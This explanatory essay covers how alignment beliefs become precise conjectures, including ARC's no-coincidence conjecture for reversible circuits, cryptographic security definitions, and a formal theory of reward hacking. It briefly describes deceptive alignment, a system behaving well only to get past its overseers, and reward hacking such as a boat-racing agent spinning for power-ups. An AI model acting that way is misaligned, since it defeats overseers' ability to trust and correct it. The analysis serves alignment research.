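# How an alignment intuition becomes a well-posed conjecture

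## What separates an intuition from a conjecture

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Many of the field's working beliefs are stated only in ordinary language. Researchers hold, for instance, that surprising behaviour in a trained system has a reason, or that an honest debater has an advantage over a dishonest one. Two people can disagree about such a statement for years without learning who is right, partly because they may interpret it differently.

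A well-posed conjecture is a statement whose terms are all defined, so that it is either true or false and an argument could in principle show which. It need not be likely to be true or easy to settle, and some well-posed conjectures in mathematics stayed open for centuries.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal structure, precisely enough for an algorithm to use the explanation. It states its beliefs formally because people find it hard to argue about whether an informal claim is true, and because a refutation might lead it to change direction.

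The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has formalised only some of its beliefs. *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives a formal version of the belief that surprising behaviour has a reason, called the no-coincidence conjecture. Mechanistic anomaly detection, noticing that an output looks good for the wrong reasons, has no formal version. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, described the hope behind it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in June 2026. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at its task. If researchers understood why a network gets a low loss, they might also notice when a low loss on a particular input came from a different mechanism. In Winer's example, the world could look good because it is good or because someone hacked the cameras.

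Winer thinks a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment (a system behaving well only to get past its overseers) and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the measure). But nobody has turned the hope into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone offered serious evidence for it. Winer cannot say how the method would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now, though many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic. None of this is a reason to think the hope is false, but nobody can yet say what would refute it.

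### The slots in a formal statement

Most people would agree that a careful reader catches misprints. Before anyone could test that belief, they would have to specify six things.

| Slot | What it settles | One way to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | What the claim is about | Pages of novels, and readers new to the book |
| Property | What has to hold of the objects | The reader underlines the misprints, a misprint being any word absent from a named dictionary |
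| Quantifiers | How many cases the claim covers | One and the same reader succeeds on at least 95% of pages |
| Distribution | What the 95% is a percentage of | Random pages from all the novels that British publishers issued in 2020 |
| Computing limits | How much effort is allowed | Five minutes a page, with the dictionary to hand |
| Error tolerance | How close to perfect counts as success | The reader misses at most one misprint in ten |

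Somebody could now test the statement by hiring readers, but they would soon discover that it is true simply because a reader who underlines every word misses nothing. This is a trivialisation, the discovery that a formal statement is true or false for a reason unrelated to the intuition behind it. We can repair the statement by adding a second error tolerance, such as at most two correct words underlined per page.

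Other choices change the claim in ways that are not visible in the English sentence. If "95% of pages" became "every page", one badly smudged page would refute it. If the five minutes became five seconds, it would probably be false for typical pages too. The dictionary test also misses "form" where the author wrote "from". Defining a misprint as any departure from the author's manuscript would include that error, but a reader who had only the page could not detect some misprints, such as a wrong date.

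In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) advises keeping the definition of an object strictly separate from the measure of its quality, because the type of object must be fixed before anyone can ask how good a particular one is. His example is the pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that should look random. Under his definition, a function that always outputs 200 zeros is still a generator. It is a very bad one, since a program that checks for 200 zeros can tell its output from real randomness almost perfectly.

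Most parts of a conjecture about mechanistic anomaly detection are fairly easy to specify. The objects are networks and inputs, the training data can supply a distribution, and one can pick a time limit and an error rate. The difficulty seems to be the property, which needs a definition of when two outputs come about for the same reason.

Some statements are nearly formal. ARC's matching sampling principle is a claim about estimating a model's average behaviour from its structure. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) call it a "semi-formalization", since it uses the word "mechanistic", which has only an informal definition. ARC researchers looked for a stronger claim that didn't need the word, partly because AI systems work much better with purely formal properties. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error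 for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a precise version of that stronger claim. They verified the counterexample in Lean, a program that checks proofs. One benefit of a precise conjecture is that it can be disproved this conclusively, which isn't possible for the principle itself while "mechanistic" remains informal.

### What makes a formalisation a good one

It is possible to fill every slot and still end up with the wrong statement. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a standard for judging the result. He called the procedure explication, and in the 1950 definition that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, it turns an "inexact, prescientific concept, the explicandum" into an exact one, the explicatum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, sets out his four criteria:

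- Similarity: the new concept preserves the intended uses of the old one, though it may depart from it considerably elsewhere.
- Exactness: the new concept belongs, where possible, to a clear and exact language.
- Fruitfulness: it supports general laws or connects with theories that already work.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do equally well otherwise, the simplest wins.

All four are matters of degree, and improving on one can mean giving up some of another. People once counted whales as fish. Biologists stopped doing so because the narrower concept was more useful to them, and Carnap thought this justified the loss of similarity to the everyday concept. The dictionary definition of a misprint is exact and simple but also loses some similarity. Carnap also wanted people to clarify, before starting, which use of a word they meant. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, defined truth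 as it applies to sentences, not the sense of "true" in "true friend".

A concept has no uniquely correct explication, and one word may need several. For example, scientists use "evidence E confirms hypothesis H" in two senses. In the absolute sense, it means that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some threshold. In the incremental sense, it means that E raises the probability of H, so P(H | E) > P(H). A positive test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 confirms the disease incrementally but leaves it very unlikely. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap traced this result to the ambiguity of "confirms", since some of the assumptions hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental confirmation.

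Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that a problem which vanishes when restated precisely was a product of loose language. That answer may be enough for some philosophical puzzles, but it is less reassuring in alignment, where the original worry is that an actual system will do harm. Proving a similar but different statement does not reduce that worry.

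### How "secure encryption" became several definitions

Before 1982, as Rogaway tells it, cryptographers trusted a scheme because clever people had failed to break it. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, asked what a public-key scheme ought to achieve. In such a scheme, anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. Existing schemes used trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse without the secret. But a function that is hard to reverse in general might be easy to reverse on English sentences, or might give away part of a message. Goldwasser and Micali compared using these functions to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Strangers cannot identify the wearer, but the wearer's mother can, and everybody sees the wearer's height and hair colour.

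Goldwasser and Micali first defined a leak broadly, as any easily evaluated yes-or-no property of the message that an adversary can efficiently work out from the encrypted text, or ciphertext. Every scheme built on trapdoor functions leaks under this definition. For example, "this message encrypts to an even number" is a property of the message, and the adversary can check it by looking at the ciphertext. They concluded that the schemes had to change, and added coin tosses to encryption so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

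They also tightened the definition. Suppose messages follow some probability distribution, and a property holds with probability p, where p is at least one half. Somebody who always guesses "yes" is right with probability p without seeing the ciphertext. A system is ε-secure if, for every easily computed property, no adversary can use the ciphertext to guess right with probability greater than p + ε. This definition includes the distribution and the error tolerance, which the first attempt left out.

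More definitions followed, and Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) sorted them by goal and attack in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*. The first goal, indistinguishability, is that an adversary learns nothing about a message from its ciphertext. The second, non-malleability, is that she cannot turn the ciphertext into a different one with a related message, such as x + 1 in place of x. In a sealed-bid auction, a rival who could do this could outbid everyone without reading any of the bids.

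The three attacks differ in what the adversary can do. In the weakest, she can only encrypt messages of her choice. In the middle one, she can also use a decryption machine until she receives her target ciphertext. In the strongest, she can keep using the machine afterwards on anything except the target.

Combining two goals with three attacks gives six definitions of security. For each pair, Bellare and colleagues proved either that the first definition implies the second or that, if any scheme meets the first, some scheme meets it but fails the second. The two goals are equivalent under the strongest attack, but no other two definitions are equivalent, so "secure" had five distinct meanings. The differences had practical consequences, since Daniel Bleichenbacher had recently shown that a popular scheme, RSA PKCS #1, fails against the middle of the three attacks, and that this caused trouble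 in a popular protocol.

In the strongest attack, the adversary has a machine that decrypts everything except the one text the adversary wants. Bellare and colleagues concede that this looks artificial if taken literally, but they favour the attack because schemes that withstand it make good parts for larger protocols. In Carnap's terms, they gave fruitfulness more weight than similarity.

### Circuits, certificates and hard cases

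These definitions use words like "easy" and "efficient", as do most formal claims in alignment. Researchers usually formalize such words as polynomial time, a running time no greater than some fixed power of the input's length n. With n = 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that needs 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. The definition is crude, since an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice. In Rogaway's matching definition of "negligible", a quantity is negligible if, for every constant c, it falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

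A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that maps input bits to output bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Claims about circuits are relevant to AI because one can rewrite a neural network with fixed-size inputs and finite-precision numbers as a circuit. Even a circuit with 300 input bits has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, so trying them all is impossible.

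If a circuit outputs 1 on some input, that input is a short certificate of the fact, because anyone can check it by running the circuit once. Questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time form the class NP. If the question is instead whether the circuit outputs 0 on every input, the "no" answers have such certificates, and the question belongs to coNP. Nobody knows a general way to give short certificates for the "yes" answers to that question, and most complexity theorists believe there is none, which means they believe NP and coNP differ. The claim "This system never does X" is similar, because a single input that makes the system do X refutes it, while confirming it may take far more than one input.

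P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) describes it as whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved it, but only a proof that P equals NP, accompanied by a fast algorithm, would do that damage.

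The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, then raised it a point when AI proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. A conjecture that assumes some problem is hard carries the risk that the assumption will be refuted.

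A verifier is an algorithm that checks an object with the help of a supplied text, called the advice string, which may explain the object. Certificates are a special case of advice. A verifier of mathematical proofs must never accept a false claim. The no-coincidence conjecture has a weaker requirement and allows some wrong acceptances.

Knowing that a problem is in NP or coNP does not settle how hard its ordinary instances are. A worst-case claim must hold for every instance, while a typical-case claim need only hold for most instances from a named distribution. Encryption needs typical-case hardness, because a code must protect ordinary messages, not just a few unusual ones. Michael Rabin's encryption scheme seemed to have this property. It encrypts a message m as the remainder of m² on division by N, a product of two large primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could find a square root for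 even 1% of the numbers that have one, in this arithmetic, could efficiently factor N, which nobody knows how to do. Goldwasser and Micali showed that this proof does not rule out someone reading 1% of the messages, or even all of them. Rabin's 1% is a share of all numbers with square roots, and the encryptions of real messages may be so sparse among them that a device could decode every message anyone ever sent and still be no use for factoring N by Rabin's argument.

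## Choosing the objects: from "coincidences have reasons" to a claim about circuits

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians feel almost certain of some claims that nobody has proved. One of his examples is that π is a normal number, which means that every sequence of digits occurs in its decimal expansion as often as it would if the digits were random. Each digit should make up a tenth of the expansion, and each pair a hundredth. When Gowers wrote, mathematicians could not even rule out that every digit of π beyond some point is a 0 or a 1.

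Gowers defends the belief that π is normal with a two-step argument. First, if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias. This step relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Second, almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits, and people have computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding a pattern.

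Milder coincidences need no reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime, although only about 7% of the numbers in that range are. By contrast, e^(π√163) is within a million millionth of a whole number, which is far too close to be luck, and advanced number theory explains it. Gowers also limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, and he spends much of the paper on what "natural" might mean.

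A reason doesn't have to be a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, which is the observation that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this should be true, but the only proof ARC knew of assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

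ARC had earlier tried to state the belief for all of mathematics. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied heuristic arguments, which treat two quantities as independent until somebody notices a connection. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so for x near N, x and x + 2 should both be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². The same reasoning gives the same figure for x and x + 1, until somebody notices that one of them is always even. In an appendix, they imagine a program that reads such arguments and assigns a probability to any mathematical sentence. To state "everything happens for a reason" formally, they ask whether a good program of this kind could leave every true sentence plausible, meaning that if any set of arguments pushes its probability to zero, some counterargument can raise it again.

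The difficulty is defining "good". A program that always sides with the longest argument would pass the test, because someone can always write a longer one. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sensible program should have, two of them still informal, and knew of no program that had all six. They proposed circuits as a simpler domain.

### Two drafts that failed

Circuits are easy to define, and many mathematical statements can be rewritten as statements about them. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. ARC rewrites it using a circuit that takes five numbers k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. The conjecture then becomes the claim that for every k above 1 there are p and q above 1 for which the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1. Each circuit handles numbers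 only up to some size, so the full conjecture needs a family of them. ARC had also tried counting triangles in graphs, but that version turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason.

In ARC's first draft about circuits, the objects were circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A random function does this with probability 1 in 2^(2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. ARC conjectured that a single polynomial-time verifier accepts every circuit that always outputs 1, when given a suitable polynomial-length advice string for that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

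One problem with this draft is that random circuits do not behave like random functions. An AND gate turns three of its four possible inputs into 0, so two different inputs to a circuit can produce identical values on all the wires at some layer, and therefore at every later layer. If a circuit has enough layers, all its inputs may merge in this way, and it computes a constant. ARC notes that some of the most natural distributions consist mostly of circuits that always output 0 or always output 1. If more than 1% of random circuits always output 1, no verifier can accept all of those and still reject 99% of random circuits, so the draft is false.

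Other ways of generating circuits avoid this. *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas* proves that many methods of growing random formulas lead to a uniform distribution over some set of functions, which can range from a single function to all of them. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) covers both extremes for layered circuits, where the number of wires per layer affects which functions can appear. So ARC could have picked a distribution under which random circuits do behave like random functions.

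But then the draft becomes trivially true, because the verifier can ignore the advice, run the circuit on seven random inputs, and accept if it outputs 1 every time. A circuit that always outputs 1 passes, while a random function passes with probability 1 in 128, which is under 1%. So the draft is either false or trivially true, depending on the distribution, and neither result bears on whether surprising behaviour has a reason.

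ARC's second draft used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits. The coincidence was that the circuit never outputs n zeros. A random function with 2²ⁿ inputs sends each one to that string with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ inputs should produce it. Sampling no longer helps the verifier, because finding one such input would take around 2ⁿ tries, or about 10³⁰ when n = 100.

But random circuits still collapsed. If a deep random circuit produces the same n-bit string for every input, that string will almost never be all zeros, so nearly every random circuit would have the property that was supposed to be outrageous.

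### The reversible version

Every gate in a reversible circuit is a bijection, so different inputs stay different through any number of layers, and the circuit cannot collapse to a constant. But the whole circuit is also a bijection, so it produces every possible output, including all zeros. ARC therefore could not simply carry over the property from the second draft.

ARC's solution was to use a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, set the last n input bits to zero, and consider only the last n output bits. Since 2n input bits remain free, the circuit then gives a map from 2n bits to n bits, as in the second draft.

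The final conjecture concerns a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P if none of the inputs that end in n zeros leads to an output that ends in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes C and an advice string π, and which meets two conditions:

- If C has P, then some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V output 1.
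- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

P stands for the outrageous coincidence, and π stands for the reason. The same V has to work for all circuits of all sizes, so it can't be tailored to a particular circuit. Without the time limit, V could run C on all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs and would need no explanation. The limit on the length of the advice π rules out giving V a list of all those results. ARC suspects that a much tighter limit would be enough, with the advice growing only slightly faster than the circuit.

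The first condition requires every circuit with P to have an advice string. The second lets V accept some circuits that lack P, as long as they make up at most 1% of random circuits. ARC therefore regards an accepted π as compelling evidence that C may have P, not as a proof.

"Random" also needs a definition. ARC thinks the exact distribution probably matters little if the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well, but it offers a concrete one. The circuit has n² layers of n gates. In every layer, the 3n wires are randomly divided among the gates, three to each. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. For n = 10, this gives 1,000 gates acting on 30 wires.

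ARC admits that it believes something stronger than the conjecture. The two conditions don't require π to describe the structure of C. A verifier might meet both using advice strings that no one would call explanations, and the conjecture would still be true.

### How unlikely the property is

Suppose a random reversible circuit behaves like a random permutation of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros (call this a hit), and these events are nearly independent. The probability of no hits is therefore about

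(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

because 1 − t is close to e⁻ᵗ when t is small. For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs to consider, each with a chance of 1 in 1,024, so one expects 1,024 hits. The probability of none at all is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

A reader of ARC's post objected that most true statements are arbitrary and have no better explanation than that somebody checked them. For instance, a simple program may happen to stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no deeper reason. Jacob Hilton of ARC answered that the principle that coincidences have reasons does not cover such cases. It applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to be explained by the number of candidates. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be. ARC chose P to be so unlikely that one would not expect any circuit to have it by chance.

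By this standard, n = 10 is too small. ARC's distribution then contains more than 10^4,600 circuits, so even with a probability of 10^(−445), many would have P by luck. But as n increases, the probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. At n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, while the probability is about 10^(−455,000).

Yet circuits with P do exist at that size. One of them flips all its input bits, so an input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. Even one such circuit among 10^70,000 is a far larger share than 10^(−455,000), so P must be much more common among real circuits than among random permutations. ARC attributes this to special structure in the circuits with P, and in this example the structure is easy to see. Eric Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, randomly chosen ones with P had very obvious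 structure. It is an open question whether this continues for large circuits.

Some structures give P a substantial chance of holding without guaranteeing it. Take a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. If the last n input bits are zeros, only n of the scrambled bits are free, so the scrambled part has 2ⁿ possible inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is one, and the probability of no hits, in which case P holds, is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P. If nothing else about the circuit shows whether P holds, V will have to accept many of the remaining 63% too, and ARC calls such false positives inevitable.

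The figure e^(−2ⁿ) depends on the assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. Gowers first studied this question in 1996, and he later conjectured that no efficient observer could tell sufficiently deep random reversible circuits from random permutations. ARC relies on a discussion in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024), which describes a related conjecture under which a depth roughly proportional to the number of wires would be enough. According to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026), Gowers's conjecture is still wide open, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

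Hilton thinks ARC would have to abandon the no-coincidence conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had P. A result by Gay, He and colleagues (2025) rules this out for some kinds of circuit. In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, they proved that for certain random circuits of modest depth, the outputs on any k different inputs are almost indistinguishable from k different random strings. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) cite this result in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* to show that P is rare.

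The case k = 2, where any two outputs are nearly independent, already gives a bound. The variance of the number of hits is then at most about its mean, 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, therefore bounds the probability of no hits by about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for n = 10. So P is provably rare for these circuits, but the claim that it is outrageously rare still depends on an unproved conjecture or on the analogy with random permutations.

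### Why checking the property is hard

If an efficient algorithm could decide whether a circuit has P, V would need no advice and the conjecture would be uninteresting. ARC reduces a known hard problem to deciding whether a circuit has P, which shows that such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

An ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1. Deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is as hard as any problem in coNP. ARC uses D to build a reversible circuit D′ on 3n bits, divided into three n-bit blocks x, y and z. D′ never changes x or y. It flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1. Running D′ twice restores the original input, so D′ is reversible.

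Consider the inputs to D′ in which z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1, z stays all zeros and the input is a hit. If D(x) = 0, z becomes all ones and the input is not a hit. D′ therefore has P exactly when D(x) = 0 for every x, that is, when D is unsatisfiable. For example, let n = 2 and let D output 1 only when both its bits are 1. Then D′ sends 110000 to itself, which is a hit, so D′ lacks P. If D instead always outputs 0, every input to D′ ending in 00 gives an output ending in 11, so D′ has P.

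In the footnote that gives this argument, ARC mistakenly writes that P holds if and only if the original circuit is satisfiable, when it should be unsatisfiable. ARC's claim that P is coNP-hard is still correct, because an efficient test for P would give an efficient test for unsatisfiability, and hence for every problem in coNP.

ARC also leaves out how to assemble D′ from small reversible gates. The usual method stores intermediate results on spare wires that start at zero, but D′ has to work whatever values its wires start with. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) needs Barrington's theorem to overcome a similar difficulty in testing whether two reversible circuits agree on every wire. P allows an easier method because only inputs that end in n zeros matter. Those n wires can serve as the spare ones, with dummy inputs added to D if there are too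 few. The circuit then only has to end with at least one of those wires at 1 exactly when D(x) = 0.

The reduction concerns the hardest circuits. If the conjecture's second condition covered 100% of the circuits without P, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP. The condition covers only 99% of them, so V can be wrong on the rest.

### The gate set is part of the statement

The choice of gates affects what a circuit can compute. The best-known reversible gate is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. ARC gives it as an example when defining reversible circuits. A commenter on the post pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends all zeros to all zeros, since each gate flips a bit only when two others are 1.

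This makes the conjecture trivially true. The string of 3n zeros ends in n zeros, and so does its output, so every such circuit has a hit and therefore lacks P. The first condition then applies to no circuits, and a verifier that rejects everything meets both conditions.

The commenter wondered how Gay and colleagues avoided the problem, since their theorems could not be true of circuits that always fix the all-zeros string. A random permutation almost never does. Gay and colleagues use a larger family of gates, each of which leaves two bits unchanged, computes some function f of them, and flips a third bit if f gives 1. The Toffoli gate is the case where f is AND, but the family includes all 16 functions of two bits, and half of them give 1 when both bits are 0. The terminology may have added to the confusion, since He and O'Donnell list "Toffoli" among the names for the whole family.

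ARC's own distribution also avoids this problem. Only one in eight of the 40,320 bijections on three bits sends 000 to 000, so a random circuit soon changes the all-zeros string. ARC's requirement of good mixing can fairly be read as already excluding circuits made only of Toffoli gates, but "good mixing" is undefined, while the list of 40,320 gates specifies exactly which gates are allowed.

Gates that act on only two bits would make the conjecture trivial in a different way. Gay and colleagues note that such gates can generate only affine permutations, in which each output bit is the sum of some of the input bits, plus possibly a constant, with 1 + 1 = 0. Checking P for such a circuit means setting the last n input bits and the last n output bits to zero, which leaves n linear equations in 2n unknowns. A computer can quickly find out whether these have a solution, so V could decide P exactly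 without any advice, and the conjecture would again be true for a reason unrelated to explanations. Three-bit gates are the smallest that make the question interesting.

### From circuits to transformers

ARC studies reversible circuits because they might help it understand neural networks. ARC believes that surprising mathematical structure in general has a complete explanation, so it believes there is one for why a trained network such as GPT-4 gets a much lower loss on its training data than a random network does. But the circuit conjecture alone implies nothing about trained networks, because both of its conditions concern reversible circuits.

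One commenter therefore urged ARC to show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, and sketched a version for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Suppose a computable process generates text that is considerably more predictable than random characters. A transformer T now has the property if it predicts this text with low average loss. The conjecture would be that, for some deterministic polynomial-time verifier, every T with the property has a suitable advice string of polynomial length, and 99% of transformers have none.

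Making this well-posed would require numbers for "low" and "considerably more predictable", and a way to draw a random transformer. The larger change is from P, a claim that something never happens, to a claim about average loss. One hit refutes P, but hits may be too rare to find by sampling. A single bad prediction hardly affects average loss. The commenter argued that testing T on a few inputs would not trivialise the new version, because a few inputs cannot refute a claim about an average.

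That argument seems to fail because V only has to tell low-loss transformers from random ones, not refute anything, and sampling is best at measuring averages such as loss. If a model chooses among 50,000 possible next words, guessing evenly among them gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, and a random transformer should do little better. If "low" means below 3, an average over a thousand sampled texts would normally separate the two groups. As long as V can generate the text efficiently, it needs no advice string, as in ARC's first draft.

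Requiring V to be deterministic does not help either. Christiano and colleagues point out that a program can replace random samples with the outputs of a pseudorandom function, and that researchers strongly believe some such functions give accurate averages for every circuit. In their view, both kinds of sampling give good evidence that a circuit usually outputs 1 but do not show why.

A repaired version might use a failure so rare that sampling would almost certainly miss it. This would suit another of ARC's aims, estimating the probability of rare but serious failures. Dunbar and Aaronson also use a "never" property in their proposal for random neural networks, where the coincidence is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative.

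## Quantifiers: claims about all policies or all goals

The no-coincidence conjecture specifies exactly which circuits it covers, but beliefs stated in ordinary language often leave out such quantifiers. For example, "a good proxy reward cannot be gamed" does not specify which behaviours it covers, nor does "a capable agent must contain a model of its world" specify what the agent is capable of.

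### Proxy rewards and the set of policies

In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a number, the reward, to each action in each state of an environment, and training adjusts an agent to collect more of it. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy. In one boat-racing game, the agent learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. This is called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is impossible.

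Their definition compares policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π has the higher value under one reward function and π′ has the higher value under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie under either reward function doesn't count as a hack.

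A pair of rewards is unhackable on a set of policies if either reward is trivial, meaning every policy in the set has the same value under it, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies in the same order. These cases are uninteresting, so the question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot's reward and the value to the owner never rank two sets of clean rooms in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns the robot more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. This analysis assumes that the robot never chooses rooms at random.

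A smaller example shows why that matters. An agent makes one choice among three actions, A, B and C.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 70%, C with probability 30% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both rewards rank the three deterministic policies in the same order. But the mixture of A and C scores higher than B on the true reward (0.7 to 0.5) and lower on the proxy (0.7 to 0.9). So the two rewards are unhackable over the deterministic policies but hackable over all policies.

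Making the proxy more accurate does not fix this. A policy that picks A with probability p and otherwise picks C has value p under both rewards, so any p between 0.5 and 0.9 produces a hack. If the proxy reward for B were 0.52, p = 0.51 would still produce a hack. Such a p exists unless the proxy reward for B is exactly 0.5, in which case the proxy is the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, any two rewards that are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial.

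The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then

J = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over all states and actions. In the three-action example, the visit counts are just the probabilities of A, B and C.

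Each policy can be drawn as a point on a map, with its visit counts as coordinates. Because reward is linear in these counts, policies with equal true reward lie on straight, parallel lines, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, a small move from any point can raise one reward and lower the other. If they run in the same direction, the two rewards rank all policies either identically or in opposite orders.

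The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains a small open region, because the argument only requires that a short step in any direction from some policy stays within the set. One example is the set of policies whose value is within any fixed ε > 0 of the best, so the theorem is relevant even to a designer who doesn't care about hacks among bad policies that training would never produce. Another is the set of policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least 99%.

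Finite sets of policies have no such region, and an environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues proved nearly the opposite, that every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking, produces such a proxy. In the three-action example, raising the reward for B from 0.5 to 1 makes it tie with A. The resulting proxy, 1, 1, 0, never ranks a worse action above a better one.

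The published version of this theorem covered slightly too many sets, because it required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is not enough. Suppose the set contains just two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other. Any non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable. The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line, because the first tie then makes every policy tie. The corrected theorem excludes these sets, which matters little in practice.

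*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also covers the case where the reward is right but the agent plans with a wrong model of its environment. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For any policy set with an open region, the result is the same as for rewards. But finite policy sets no longer guarantee an interesting safe pair. In one counterexample, the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, each with a right action worth 1 and a wrong action worth 0. One policy takes the right action in both states, one takes it in only one state, and one takes it in neither. Every model ranks these three policies in the same order, so all models are equivalent.

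How worrying the impossibility result is also depends on the quantifier inside the definition of "hackable". A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not training would find such a pair. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing agent that solved climate change instead would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward. That policy counts towards hackability, but nobody expects an agent to find it while learning to wash dishes.

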